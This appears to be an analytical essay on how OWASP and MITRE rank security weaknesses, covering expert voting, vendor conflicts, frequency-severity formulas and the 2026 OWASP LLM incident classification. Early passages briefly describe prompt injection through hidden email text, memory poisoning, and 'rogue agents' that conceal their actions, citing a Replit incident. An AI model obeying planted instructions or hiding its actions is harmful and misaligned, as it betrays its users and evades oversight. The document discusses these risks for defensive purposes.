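| ASI06 | Memory & Context Poisoning | Planted content changes the agent's behaviour long afterwards | Gemini memory attack | LLM05:2026 Data and Model Poisoning, in part |
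| ASI07 | Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Forged messages misdirect a group of agents | – | None |
| ASI08 | Cascading Failures | A false signal spreads through automated steps and does more harm at each one | – | None |
| ASI09 | Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A confident explanation persuades a person to approve a harmful action | – | LLM07:2026 Misinformation, in part |
| ASI10 | Rogue Agents | The agent conceals what it does or pursues aims of its own | Replit "meltdown" | None |

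Goal hijack, the supply chain entry and unexpected code execution largely restate LLM entries for models that can act. Tool misuse and privilege abuse split Excessive Agency into what the agent does with its functions and what its permissions allow. Human-agent trust exploitation is closer to the 2023 Overreliance entry than to Misinformation. The clearest additions are forged messages between agents, cascading failures and rogue agents. Memory poisoning, which the LLM group left off its 2026 list, is a borderline case.

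Lambros, who runs the consultancy RockCyber, explained the division between the lists when OWASP announced the agentic one. He said LLM security had focused on single interactions with a model, while agentic security deals with models that can plan, persist and delegate. The mail assistant that obeyed white text in a stranger's email fails as a component if it reads the text once and writes a bad reply. It fails as an actor if it stores the instruction and follows it a week later, or passes it to another agent that handles contracts.

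The boundary between the LLM and agent lists is loose. Excessive Agency is on the LLM list, although the risk doesn't apply to a model with no tools or permissions. A team building an agent needs both lists, but prompt injection at the top of the LLM list and goal hijack at the top of the agent list are not independent findings, because the same OWASP project publishes both lists and the two entries describe much the same attack.

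### The case for a vote

The main reason to ask practitioners is that they see attacks the public never hears about. People who test systems or investigate break-ins usually work under confidentiality agreements, but they can still give prompt injection a high score without naming a client. This argument applies only to voters who have handled such cases, and an ordinary ballot gives their scores the same weight as those of people who have only read about the attacks. Asking voters how many cases they have handled would help distinguish the two groups.

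Votes can also cover threats too new to have left a record. The best evidence comes from OWASP's older web list. Andrew van der Stock added cross-site request forgery to it in 2007, when there were no data on the problem. In this attack, a malicious page makes a visitor's browser send commands to another site where the visitor is logged in. In OWASP's *Your 2018 Board has been elected* (2017), van der Stock writes that nearly every application had the flaw in 2007 and fewer than 5% had it ten years later. He credits the decline partly to the list and partly to modern programming frameworks that prevent the flaw automatically. As another success, OWASP (2017) cites the 2010 and 2013 editions' warnings about out-of-date software components, which one analysis later linked to 24% of data breaches.

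Both examples show that experts can correctly identify a risk before the data arrive. They are weaker evidence for voting, because the editors made the 2007 addition on their own judgement. They are also successes that OWASP chose to recall, and nobody can calculate a success rate without knowing how many predictions failed.

The last step in the argument, that combining many judgements cancels out individual errors, depends on people making different mistakes. If they all make the same one, adding voters only makes the wrong answer look more certain.

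Voters in a small professional field can make the same mistakes for many reasons. One is what psychologists call availability, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Voters may overestimate how common an attack is because they remember a dramatic conference demonstration of it. Lambros and Wilson list availability among the weaknesses of the expert vote, along with a bias towards recent events.

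It is harder to tell whether voters anchored on last year's list. Prompt injection came first again in 2026, but the same voters ranked memory poisoning, a new entry, fourth, so they were not simply copying the old order. OWASP could test for anchoring by hiding the old ranks from voters and comparing the scores of new entries with those of returning ones.

Self-selection may be the most serious of these problems. People vote because they follow the project and care about the result, which makes them unlike the average developer or security manager. More ballots reduce random error but not this bias, so 500 self-selected voters could easily be less representative than a carefully drawn sample of 50.

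Some voters and contributors also have money at stake. On the day it published the 2025 edition, OWASP announced its first 11 sponsors, including Palo Alto Networks, Snyk and several AI security startups. When the agentic list came out, the security firm HUMAN used its endorsement of the list to promote AgenticTrust, its product for governing agents. Michael Bargury of Zenity, who sat on the agentic list's review board, said in OWASP's announcement of the 2026 LLM list that Excessive Agency's rise to third place "tells enterprises where to start". He advised them to limit what a fooled agent can reach.

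None of this shows that anyone voted dishonestly. People who build defences against an attack often know the most about it, and a list made without them would probably be worse. They may also have gone into the business because they thought the risk was serious. An outsider who sees only the final ranking can't tell that belief from self-interest.

### The 2017 dispute

OWASP has already faced an open accusation of this kind. In April 2017 it published a draft of its new web list with an entry called A7, "Insufficient Attack Protection", under which applications should detect, respond to and block attacks. According to NetSPI's *Application Self Protection*, OWASP justified the addition with data showing that most applications lacked even basic capabilities of this sort.

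But Contrast Security sold such a capability in the form of runtime application self-protection (RASP), software that works inside a running program and stops attacks on it. Jeff Williams, the company's founder and technology chief, was also one of the web list's two founding leaders. The blog post *OWASP Top10 2017 draft released* (2017) accused the company of lobbying the entry onto the list. Johansson (2018), in *OWASP Top 10 2017*, a talk based on van der Stock's material, recorded the complaint that A7 and another new entry, on poorly protected programming interfaces, amounted to "failure to buy a tool". He listed it under criticism "valid and invalid", without marking which criticisms were valid.

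TechBeacon's *OWASP's Top Ten update* pointed out that makers of vulnerability scanners and operators of bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for finding flaws, used the list to classify what they found. A new entry could therefore change many products, as well as affect one company's sales.

In *Adding "A7: Insufficient Attack Protection" to the OWASP Top 10*, Williams denied any motive other than concern for security. He wrote that he had taught the idea for at least 15 years, that more than 20 vendors sold RASP, and that developers could take some of the measures themselves or use free tools. He added that his company gained far more from established entries such as SQL injection. That last point isn't very reassuring, since he was conceding that his company, a security vendor, profits from much of the list.

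A commercial interest in A7 did not settle which side a company took. Waratek also sold RASP and could have expected to benefit, but it asked OWASP to remove the entry because the lack of a product or process is not a vulnerability in the usual sense. The blog post *OWASP Top 10 A7 Thoughts* (2017) supported the idea but rejected any requirement to install RASP, noting that many applications already protect themselves by locking an account after several wrong passwords. So there was a real case for the entry, whatever Contrast's motives.

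OWASP at first defended its procedure. In May, OWASP (2017) published a response from the senior employee responsible for its projects, who said he had seen no breach of the rules and invited anyone who had seen one to file a complaint. He noted that the call for data had been public and that anyone could download the results. His response answered the charge of secrecy, but not the objection that a list's leader should not help choose an entry from which his company could profit.

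Within weeks, Williams and his co-leader Dave Wichers handed the project to van der Stock, who brought in further leaders. At a meeting in June, participants agreed to ask OWASP's board to require major projects to have at least two leaders from different firms, to avoid real or perceived control by one vendor. OWASP's *Connector August 2017* (2017) added that developers must be able to deal with every entry without paying for tools or services. OWASP also chose two entries by public survey, and the final list left out the two disputed entries.

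One of the entries chosen through the survey was Insufficient Logging and Monitoring. Like A7, it describes a missing defence that companies sell products to supply. Van der Stock acknowledged that many people saw it as a missing control and not a weakness, but kept it because the community had chosen it. The reforms had changed who made the decision, and that was enough to make this entry acceptable despite its similarity to A7.

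The current LLM list meets the 2017 standards in at least two respects. Wilson and Lambros work for different firms, and Wilson's main recommendations, such as read-only tools and human approval for risky actions, don't require a purchase. Neither safeguard shows whether vendors' employees give higher scores than other voters do to the risks their companies sell protection against. To find out, OWASP would have to record each voter's employer and compare the ballots.

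## Ranking by frequency and severity

Compilers of lists for ordinary software can replace most of the voting with counts, because they have test results from millions of web applications and public records of well over a hundred thousand vulnerabilities. This makes OWASP's Top 10 for web applications and MITRE's CWE Top 25 the natural standard for judging AI lists. MITRE is the American non-profit that maintains the CWE catalogue of weakness types. Both lists rank weaknesses by how common they are and how much damage they do, but they count in different ways, and the counting method greatly affects the rankings.

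### The web Top 10 of 2025

Twelve named organisations, including Veracode, Sonar and Bugcrowd, and several anonymous ones contributed test results on more than 2.8 million applications, according to OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025). OWASP asked them for the number of applications they had tested in each year since 2021, and for the number in which they had found each weakness at least once. Dividing the second number by the first gives the incidence rate:

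$$\text{incidence rate} = \frac{\text{applications with at least one instance}}{\text{applications tested}}$$

OWASP ignores how often a weakness occurs within one application, so four instances count the same as 4,000. It does this because a person who finds the same flaw on every page of a site tends to record it once, while an automated scanner lists every instance.

Suppose testers examine 100 applications. They find weakness X once in each of 30 applications, and weakness Y 4,000 times in one application and once in another. A raw count gives 30 for X and 4,001 for Y, although only two development teams have a problem with Y. The incidence rate, which is the share of applications with the weakness, is 30% for X and 2% for Y.

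OWASP measures severity with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a set of rules for scoring a vulnerability from 0 to 10. One part of the score, exploitability, depends on factors such as whether the attacker needs an account or a victim to click on something. The other part, impact, covers damage to the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. OWASP took about 175,000 CVE records that name a weakness type and averaged each part of the score for each type.

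The averages depend somewhat on which version of CVSS the scorers used. Impact scores were almost a point and a half higher in version 3 than in version 2, and exploitability scores were nearly half a point lower, so OWASP weighted the two versions by their share of the records. It left out version 4, which no longer provides impact and exploitability scores in a convenient form. Weighting cannot fix the mismatch between the incidence rates, which describe the applications that contributors tested, and the severity scores, which describe published vulnerabilities, many of them in quite different software.

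The final order depends on more than incidence. Broken Access Control, where users can reach data or functions that should be closed to them, ranks first with an average incidence of 3.73%. Cryptographic Failures has a slightly higher rate, 3.80%, but ranks fourth, and Security Misconfiguration ranks second with 3.00%. OWASP's introduction to the list doesn't give a formula for combining incidence, exploitability and impact, so readers can't recompute the order from these figures.

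OWASP fills eight of the ten places from data and two from a survey of practitioners. It can take years for researchers to work out how to test for a new weakness and for toolmakers to automate the test, and some weaknesses may never be testable at scale. The survey places appear to have gone to Software Supply Chain Failures, ranked third, and Security Logging and Alerting Failures, ranked ninth. Supply chain failures had the fewest occurrences in the test data but the highest average scores for exploitability and impact.

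NVISO's *OWASP Top 10 2025*, written by a tester at the security company, supports filling some places on the list by survey. Outside testers rarely see a company's logs, and they often work on a test copy of the application where logging is set up differently. A low count of logging failures is therefore weak evidence that they are rare.

The survey is small compared with the test data. longform.social's *Software supply chain risks join the OWASP top 10 list* reports 221 respondents. The list has more data behind it than any other in the field, but a supplementary category outside the ten, on misplaced trust in AI-written code, is based on judgement. Tanya Janca, one of the list's lead authors, says in the same article that the team had no data showing that such code was significantly riskier than human code, and added the category because of community feedback and professional experience.

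### The CWE Top 25

MITRE now relies less on opinion than OWASP does. It built the 2011 Top 25 from surveys and interviews, as SecurityWeek reported, and switched to vulnerability data in 2019. The 2025 edition uses 39,080 CVE records published between June 2024 and June 2025. MITRE used these records to rank 571 weaknesses, according to its *2025 "On the Cusp" Weaknesses Insights* (2025), and listed the top 25.

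MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025) gives the formula. Let n be the number of records that name a weakness as the root cause, and s the average CVSS score of those records. MITRE rescales both so that they run from 0 to 1, multiplies them and then multiplies by 100:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{n - n_{\min}}{n_{\max} - n_{\min}} \times \frac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}$$

Here the minimum and maximum of n are the smallest and largest counts for any weakness, and the minimum and maximum of s are the lowest and highest CVSS scores in the data.

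In the following invented example, counts run from 1 to 5,001 and CVSS scores from 2 to 10:

| Weakness | Records | Average CVSS | Frequency, rescaled | Severity, rescaled | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, common and moderate | 2,501 | 6.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 25 |
| B, rare and severe | 251 | 9.6 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 4.75 |

A scores more than five times as high as B. Even a severity of 10 would only raise B's score to 5. To match A, B would need more than 1,300 records.

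A common weakness can rank above a more severe one. In MITRE's *2021 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2021), cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's script runs in another visitor's browser, came second with 3,564 records, although its average severity of 5.80 was the lowest of the top 40. Expression language injection had an average severity of 9.05 but came 30th, with only 128 records.

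### The argument over frequency

The ranking depends mostly on frequency, even though frequency and severity both run from 0 to 1. When two factors are multiplied, the order of the results depends mostly on whichever varies more in proportion, and frequency varies far more than severity. A few weaknesses have thousands of records each and most have very few, while average severities are all fairly close together.

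Galhardo, Mell and colleagues (2020), in *Measurements of the Most Significant Software Security Weaknesses*, ranked the 124 weaknesses in data on the 17,308 vulnerabilities published for 2019, once with MITRE's formula and once by frequency alone. Top lists of any given length never differed by more than three entries between the two rankings, and the two top 20s contained exactly the same weaknesses. Only one of the ten most severe weaknesses made the top 20. MITRE's scores had a correlation of at least 0.97 with frequency and at most 0.25 with severity, however the researchers grouped the data.

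They also found a smaller fault in the rescaling. MITRE compares a weakness's average severity with the highest and lowest scores of individual vulnerabilities. Averages never reach those extremes, so the severity factor covers only part of the range from 0 to 1 and has even less influence.

Their replacement takes the logarithm of the count twice, which compresses the differences between large counts, and rescales severity between the lowest and highest averages. In the invented example, the double logarithm alone raises A's frequency factor from 0.50 to 0.96 and B's from 0.05 to 0.80. With the severity factors unchanged, the scores become 48 for A and 76 for B, which reverses their order. On the 2019 data, the new scores correlated at 0.66 or higher with severity and usually above 0.8 with frequency. SQL injection, in which a user's input runs as a database command, came first among the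 more specific weaknesses. Cross-site scripting dropped out of the top 20.

Whether MITRE's formula is wrong depends on what the list is for. MITRE says that a mistake developers rarely make shouldn't be on the list, however bad its consequences, which is reasonable for a list meant to change developers' habits. Multiplying a count by an average also gives a total, so the formula would rank weaknesses by roughly the total harm they could do if CVSS points measured harm in equal units. They probably don't, since a vulnerability that scores 10 can let an attacker take over an entire system, and two that score 5 are unlikely to be as bad. Galhardo and colleagues concede that nobody has a true ranking to check either formula against. Their objection is better founded as a complaint about labelling, because MITRE presented the formula as a combination of frequency and severity, but it produced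 a list of the most frequent weaknesses.

MITRE accepted the criticism but kept the formula. In 2021 it wrote that the criticism seemed to apply to that year's list and that it might choose a new metric for 2022. It then tested an experimental replacement. MITRE's *Supplemental Details* (2022) reports that the criticism still applied and that several weaknesses fell more than ten places under the new scoring. The published 2022 list used the old formula, as did the 2024 and 2025 lists.

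MITRE has changed the data that go into the formula. In 2024 and 2025 it asked the organisations that issue CVE records to check how they had classified their own vulnerabilities, and in 2025 it also gave them suggestions from a language model. They replied about only 26% of the records MITRE sent them that year. MITRE made a bigger change in 2025 when it stopped converting every classification to a simplified set of 130 weaknesses. Until then, it had counted a specific weakness outside that set under the nearest broader one in the set, or dropped it if there was none.

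That change moved entries even though the underlying flaws stayed the same. Improper privilege management has 219 records when counted alone. Under the old rule it would have had 633 and probably stayed in the top 25, according to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025). Heap-based buffer overflow (writing past the end of a memory block allocated while the program runs) used to count towards out-of-bounds write. In 2025 it became a separate entry in 16th place, and out-of-bounds write fell from second to fifth. Splitting an entry can push prompt injection down an AI list in the same way.

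MITRE also acknowledges a bias towards coding mistakes and against design faults. One web application can have dozens of cross-site scripting flaws but only one weak login system, even if that system exposes everything. MITRE suggested counting the share of products with at least one case of each weakness, which would be close to OWASP's incidence rate.

### Known exploited weaknesses

Attackers might never use a published vulnerability, so the US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a catalogue of those they have used, called Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV). MITRE applies the Top 25 formula to the KEV records alone and publishes the result as a separate top ten.

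The order in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) is very different from a ranking by records of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEV). OS command injection, in which input runs as a command to the operating system, is first among exploited weaknesses but ninth in the Top 25. The third and fourth entries, cross-site request forgery and missing authorisation, have no KEV records. Across all 25 entries, the two orders correlate only weakly, with a Spearman's rho of about 0.33. A team that wants to stop current attacks would do better to start from the KEV list.

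But the 2025 edition of the KEV list uses only 182 records, fewer than one for every 200 in the main data. MITRE limited the list to ten weaknesses because, according to its *CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Methodology*, a single record can change a rank below tenth place, and the weakness in 11th place had only four records.

If exploited vulnerabilities turn up independently, a count of n typically varies by about the square root of n through chance alone. That is about 60, or less than 2%, for the 3,564 cross-site scripting records of 2021, but two, or 50%, for a count of four. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses* lists 14, 12 and 11 records for the weaknesses in second, third and fourth place, and differences that small could easily be due to chance.

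The ranks have changed considerably from year to year. Use after free, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released, was first in 2023, ninth in 2024 with five records, and second in 2025 with 14. Ranks also change with the time window. The security company Cyble counted the 245 vulnerabilities that CISA added to the catalogue in 2025, whereas MITRE selected records published from June 2024 to June 2025. OS command injection came first in both. But use after free was fourth in Cyble's count and second on MITRE's list, while deserialisation of untrusted data (rebuilding a program's objects from input an attacker controls) was second in Cyble's count and fifth on MITRE's list.

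### The hardware list

Data on flaws in computer chips are scarcer still, so MITRE supplemented them with expert opinion. For the 2025 list of Most Important Hardware Weaknesses, a working group collected 4,112 entries from CVE records, manufacturers' advisories and research papers. MITRE's *2025 CWE MIHW Methodology* (2025) reports that only 478 were usable. Most of the rest concerned software, firmware or protocols, 234 were duplicates, and the group could not establish the root cause of 366.

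The group then polled specialists twice. In the first poll, 15 valid responses nominated weaknesses for the list. The group combined the most frequent nominations with the most common weaknesses in the data, which gave 36 candidates, and 18 valid responses to the second poll rated them. Each candidate thus had one rank from the experts and one from the data. MITRE added the two ranks and converted the sum to a score from 0 to 100:

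$$\text{score} = 100 \times \left(1 - \frac{\text{sum of ranks} - 2}{70}\right)$$

Candidates with a score of at least 60 made the list. A weakness that the experts ranked tenth and that came 20th in the data has a rank sum of 30 and just qualifies. MITRE did not include severity directly in the score because it found no standard way to do so.

Adding ranks gives opinion and data equal influence, whereas the 2026 OWASP LLM list gives votes three times the weight of incidents. Adding ranks also avoids the problem with the Top 25 formula, since ranks are evenly spaced even when the counts are very uneven. However, a weakness that leads by one record gets the same rank as one that leads by 50.

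The two halves of the hardware score are not fully independent. Specialists in the first poll received a summary of the most common weaknesses in the data before making their nominations, so some may have repeated it. MITRE also found later that errors in cleaning up the responses had wrongly put two weaknesses into the second poll. It published the final list without ranks, which seems right for a list that depends on 18 ratings and 478 records. By contrast, OWASP's LLM group, which had about 29 voters, numbered its entries from one to ten.

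### What AI applications lack

These methods work best with stable categories, meaningful severity scores and large samples. AI applications fall short on all of them, though not equally.

The categories are the easiest to fix. According to MITRE's *Twenty Years of Community-Developed Cybersecurity Weakness Knowledge*, CWE grew out of a collection of more than 1,500 vulnerabilities that researchers had sorted into about 290 types by 2006. MITRE is still adjusting CWE, and the work on AI is at an earlier stage. A CWE working group is responsible for filling gaps in its coverage of AI weaknesses, and MITRE scheduled a new version, CWE 5.0, for 28 October 2026. According to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026), the new format can record that two weaknesses overlap and describe stages of development specific to AI. OWASP has renamed, merged or redefined most of its LLM entries within three years, so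 even a perfect count from 2023 would be hard to compare with one from 2026.

Severity is harder to measure than frequency. A CVSS base score rates a vulnerability without considering any particular user's environment. That works tolerably for a flaw in a web server, because web servers do much the same job everywhere. The damage from a prompt injection varies much more with the tools the model has, so an average score would mostly reflect which applications were in the sample. An exploitability score also means little for misinformation, which needs no attacker.

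The shortage of data may be the hardest problem to fix. MITRE notes that CVE records usually don't cover online services or software that an organisation builds for its own use. Many LLM applications are one or the other. A company that finds a prompt injection flaw in its customer-service chatbot can fix it on its own servers without issuing a record, so MITRE's method would miss the flaw even if the categories and scores were perfect.

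Incidence rates avoid that gap, since testers can examine private applications, but they rely on a test giving the same result each time it is repeated. An input that exploits a web form through SQL injection normally works every time, whereas a hidden instruction may fail 49 times against a language model and work on the 50th. If an attack succeeds in 2% of attempts, a tester who tries it ten times has an 18% chance of recording the weakness, and one who tries it 200 times has a 98% chance. Two companies could therefore test the same application and report opposite results, and an incidence rate that pooled their work would partly depend on how many attempts each made. Contributors to an AI version of OWASP's data set would have to agree on the number of attempts before their figures could be combined.

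## Counting AI incidents and correcting the count

OWASP's web list draws on pooled test results, but OWASP has none for LLM applications, so its 2026 LLM list draws on public reports. Lambros and Wilson collected reports of AI flaws and failures, used language models to sort them under the twenty candidate entries, estimated how often the models sorted them wrongly, and corrected the counts. The 2026 list combines the resulting ranking, which is based only on incidents, with the practitioners' vote.

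### The records

The analysis starts from a fixed corpus of 7,714 records. Wilson told ReversingLabs that 6,639 of them had enough detail to sort. Three vulnerability databases supplied 6,297 of these: CVE, GitHub's Security Advisories (GHSA) and OSV, which covers open-source software. The other 342 come from AIAAIC, a collection of harms and controversies involving AI and algorithms. The security records are written in the style of engineering notes, while the harm records are written more like news stories.

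About 95% of the sorted corpus therefore consists of disclosed vulnerabilities, which are flaws that somebody found, possibly before any attacker did. Most of the records describe flaws like the mail assistant's missing approval step rather than attacks like the theft of the contract, although OWASP promotes the 2026 list as grounded in "thousands of real-world AI security incidents".

Lambros and Wilson found the vulnerability records by searching for AI-related keywords, which also turn up flaws that have little to do with language models. As an indication of how many, *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (2025) reports that only 98 of 529 CVE records for LLM software (18.5%) concerned something specific to language models, such as model files or prompt templates. Unrelated flaws, such as a bug in an AI product's login page, are poor evidence about which AI risks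 are common.

### Sorting the records and checking the labels

Three language models (Qwen 235B, Llama 405B and DeepSeek V3) separately assigned each record to one of the twenty candidates or marked it out of scope. Lambros and Wilson took agreement among all three as a sign that the label was reliable, and three different answers as a sign that the record was ambiguous.

They then measured the classifier's *precision*, the share of records labelled with an entry that belong there, and its *recall*, the share of records belonging to an entry that it finds. They checked 323 labels by hand, and one reviewer made an answer key for 1,200 records. For each record, the reviewer chose a label from the text alone, then looked at the three models' votes and made a final decision.

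Lambros and Wilson use the 2025 entry numbers, so their "LLM03" is Supply Chain and not Excessive Agency. Precision was highest for Prompt Injection and Supply Chain, at 93% each. It was below 50% for four candidates:

| Candidate | Precision | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-Modal Safety Bypass (attacks through images, video or audio) | 44% | A deepfake also fits misinformation or deliberate abuse |
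| Fine-tuning subversion | 33% | Only one precision observation |
| Hidden Context Exposure | 31% | Many cases also involve prompt injection |
| Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | 13% | The classifier confuses it with data poisoning |

Only about one in eight of the records labelled as vector and embedding weaknesses belonged there. The 33% for fine-tuning subversion means even less than it seems to. The model starts by treating every precision from 0 to 100% as equally likely. If k of n checked labels are right, its average estimate becomes

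$$\frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

With one check and no correct labels, this candidate's estimated precision is 1/3. The 90% interval runs from 3% to 78%, so the true precision is practically unknown.

### From a labelled count to an estimate

The correction is roughly

$$\text{true count} \approx \text{labelled count} \times \frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}$$

Multiplying by precision removes the records that don't belong to the entry. Dividing by recall adds back the ones the classifier missed. Here are two invented entries:

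| | Entry A | Entry B |
|---|---|---|
| Records labelled | 200 | 400 |
| Precision | 90% | 30% |
| Correctly labelled | 180 | 120 |
| Recall | 60% | 80% |
| Estimated true count | 300 | 150 |

B has twice as many labels as A but only half as many estimated cases, so the correction reverses their order.

Precision and recall are themselves estimates. Suppose the checks narrow A's precision to between 85% and 95% and its recall to between 50% and 70%. A's true count could then range from 243 to 380. If B's precision is between 15% and 50% and its recall between 70% and 90%, its true count could range from 67 to 286. A is still probably more common, but the ranges overlap.

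Lambros and Wilson handle this with a Bayesian model, which starts from a range of plausible values for each unknown and updates it with the data. The model allows counts to vary more than they would if incidents happened independently. They drew 16,000 sets of plausible values from the model and ranked the entries in each set. This gives each entry a range of possible ranks, which is wider for poorly measured entries.

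According to the paper's explanation of the correction, entries with low precision get large upward corrections. This contradicts the formula above, in which low precision lowers an estimate and only low recall raises it.

### The ranking from incidents alone

These are some of the results, with ranks out of twenty:

| Candidate | Median rank | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 2 | 1–5 |
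| Weaponized LLM Abuse | 8 | 3–15 |
| Prompt Injection | 12 | 4–18 |
| MCP Tool Interface Exploitation | 16 | 6–20 |
| Persistent Memory Poisoning | 16 | 6–20 |

Sensitive Information Disclosure also ranks near the top, with an interval of about first to sixth. Many of the other intervals span ten or more places. Prompt Injection could rank anywhere from fourth to 18th even though its labels are among the most precise, so most of its uncertainty probably comes from recall and from the entries it is ranked against.

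The analysis can't reliably rank Data and Model Poisoning, Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, or Unbounded Consumption. Nearly all of their records come from one of the two groups, security or harm, so Lambros and Wilson could not check one group against the other. Public databases can still contain such cases. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) sorted 100 GitHub advisories by hand and found that 17 involved unbounded consumption.

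### Assumptions about the harm records

All 323 hand checks of precision covered security records. For harm records, Lambros and Wilson had the model start by treating every precision value as equally likely, which gives an average of 50%. They also had no direct measurement of recall on harm records for 16 of the 20 candidates, so they assumed it was about 1% for those.

These assumptions could matter a great deal. In the simple formula, a harm record with 50% precision and 1% recall stands for about 50 real cases, while a record labelled as entry A above stands for 1.5. The assumed recall is very uncertain, with a 90% range from about 0.05% to 2.9%, so one harm record could stand for anything from 17 cases to nearly 1,000. The full model is more complicated, and the actual effect may be smaller. Lambros and Wilson call the 1% figure conservative, but it is conservative only about the classifier's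 skill, and assuming such low recall raises the estimated number of harms.

The 1% figure also fits badly with their definition of recall, which covers only what the classifier finds among the records it reads. Eight harm records labelled with one entry would imply 400 true cases, but the group contains only 342 records of all kinds. A recall of 1% makes sense only if it also allows for incidents that never reached the database, which their definition excludes.

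Misinformation is probably the entry most exposed to this problem. Lambros and Wilson acknowledge that its incident signal depends on the harm records, whose precision they did not measure. Its rank interval, first to fifth, looks narrow but can't account for the possibility that the starting assumptions are badly wrong.

### One reviewer's answer key

One person, the project's author, decided the labels for all 1,200 records in the answer key. The author's first label, chosen before seeing the models' votes, differed from their consensus 75% of the time. The final label differed from the consensus on 553 records, or 46%.

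If the 75% covers the whole answer key, the reviewer initially disagreed with the models on about 900 records and must have switched to their answer on at least roughly 350 of them after seeing it. Some of these switches were surely good corrections, since three votes can help a tired reader notice something they missed. But the blind step was meant to keep the models' mistakes out of the answer key, and letting the reviewer see the votes before making a final decision weakens that protection.

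Lambros and Wilson call the single reviewer their central limitation and blame the disagreement on ambiguous categories. A second reviewer would show how much of the disagreement comes from the categories and how much from one person's reading of them. People can apply the OWASP entries fairly consistently under better conditions. Two members of Shifat's team independently sorted their 100 advisories and reached a kappa of 0.76. Their task was easier because they had already removed advisories for software unrelated to language models and could give one advisory several labels.

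Lambros and Wilson also tried their method on 46 incidents that OWASP's agentic security group had collected and labelled separately. The method reproduced 26% of the labels, or about 12 if each incident had one label. They present this as modest corroboration, but it seems more like a warning about the method, even allowing for the small sample and the different kind of incident.

### The records that fit no entry

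Lambros and Wilson make two statements about out-of-scope records that are hard to reconcile. They first say that the models' consensus placed 2,394 records, more than a third of the labelled corpus, out of scope. Later they say that the 2026 classifier assigns every record to an entry, even the roughly 38% of the answer key that is out of scope.

The most likely explanation is that they used two different classifiers. They describe the public repository as having the base classifier's labels in one file and the three models' votes in another. Only the three models could mark a record out of scope. The model comparison described below also evaluates the base classifier and the three-model ensemble separately.

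Lambros and Wilson call the three-model vote "our classifier", but the incident ranking seems to rest on the base classifier's counts. They don't make clear which of the two classifiers the precision figures describe. If the figures describe the three-model vote, using them to correct the counts would adjust for the wrong classifier's mistakes. The base classifier's average precision on the answer key can't exceed about 62%, because it assigns every out-of-scope record to an entry.

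Lambros and Wilson describe the 2,394 out-of-scope records as real AI harms, such as facial recognition that misidentifies people and hiring tools that discriminate. But the corpus has only 342 harm records, so at least 2,052 of the out-of-scope records must have come from vulnerability databases, which don't normally cover biased hiring. They also attribute the large number of Weaponized LLM Abuse cases (863) to deepfakes and disinformation, although at least 521 of those cases must have come from vulnerability databases.

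Either many of these records are mislabeled ordinary software bugs, or Lambros and Wilson describe the split between security and harm records incorrectly. The first would be consistent with a keyword search that picks up anything mentioning AI. The second would be worse for the ranking, because the correction treats security and harm records so differently.

Outsiders can check part of this. The published files give the label, the classifier's stated reason and the group for all 6,639 records, along with the text of 6,142. The answer key shows the blind label, the models' consensus and the final decision separately. Lambros and Wilson also fixed the model's specification before looking at any results. But the records carry internal numbers instead of CVE or AIAAIC identifiers, so readers can't use the files to trace a record directly to its source.

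### Would better models change the ranking?

To test whether the ranking depends on the classifier, Lambros and Wilson had four other models label the evaluation records. They decided in advance that a model would win only if it beat the base classifier on balanced accuracy and passed a significance test. Balanced accuracy gives rare categories as much weight as common ones.

| Classifier | Balanced accuracy |
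|---|---|
| Base classifier | 0.863 |
| Llama 405B | 0.744 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.733 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.711 |
| Mistral Large 2411 | 0.691 |

None of the four models won. The base classifier's counts also ranked the entries in nearly the same order as the answer key (Spearman's rho of 0.918). The models' order was no better. Combining them improved rho by only 0.009 (95% interval from −0.032 to 0.050).

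The high rho is evidence for the order, because a classifier can mislabel individual records and still get the order right if its mistakes roughly cancel out. But rho measures agreement with one reviewer's labels on the same 1,200 records that supplied the error estimates. It can't show that the corpus represents what happens in the world, or that the assumptions about harm records are right.

Balanced accuracy may also have favoured the base classifier. Lambros and Wilson give the chance level as about 0.5, which suggests they scored a separate yes-or-no decision for each entry. On that measure, a classifier that never answers "none of these" avoids wrongly rejecting records that belong on the list. The base classifier recognised none of the out-of-scope records, while one of the newer competitors recognised 49%.

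Three of the four competing models had already voted on the corpus, so they were not much of a fresh test. All four are open-weight models (anyone can download them) from 2024 and 2025. Lambros and Wilson call them frontier models, but by August 2026 they were well behind the best available.

Newer models may do better. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compared eight models with two human experts on ten incidents, using five classification schemes. With the original instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 matched or exceeded the agreement between the two experts on three schemes. After the researchers clarified the instructions for one difficult scheme, Opus 4.6 reached that level on all five. MIT developed and tested the clarifications on the same ten incidents, and none of the schemes was an OWASP list, so the pilot is only a reason to repeat the OWASP test with current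 models.

The experts often disagreed. Their weighted kappa on the severity of harm was 0.31, which shows why an answer key needs ratings from more than one person.

### What never reaches a public database

Even a perfect classifier can sort only reported incidents. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six stages an incident must pass to enter a database. Someone has to be able to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, record it and pass the record to someone who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit its definition of an incident. If half of the incidents reaching each stage passed it, fewer than 2% of all incidents would enter the database.

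The losses are not equal across risks. CVE suits a flaw in a specific version of a product, as RockCyber's *Two witnesses disagree about prompt injection* (2026) explains. In a prompt injection, the model works as designed but acts on text it should not have trusted, so there may be no faulty version to name and no patch to issue. The vendor may not agree that anything is broken. Memory poisoning leaves even less to report if the planted instruction takes effect weeks later and nobody connects the effect to the planting.

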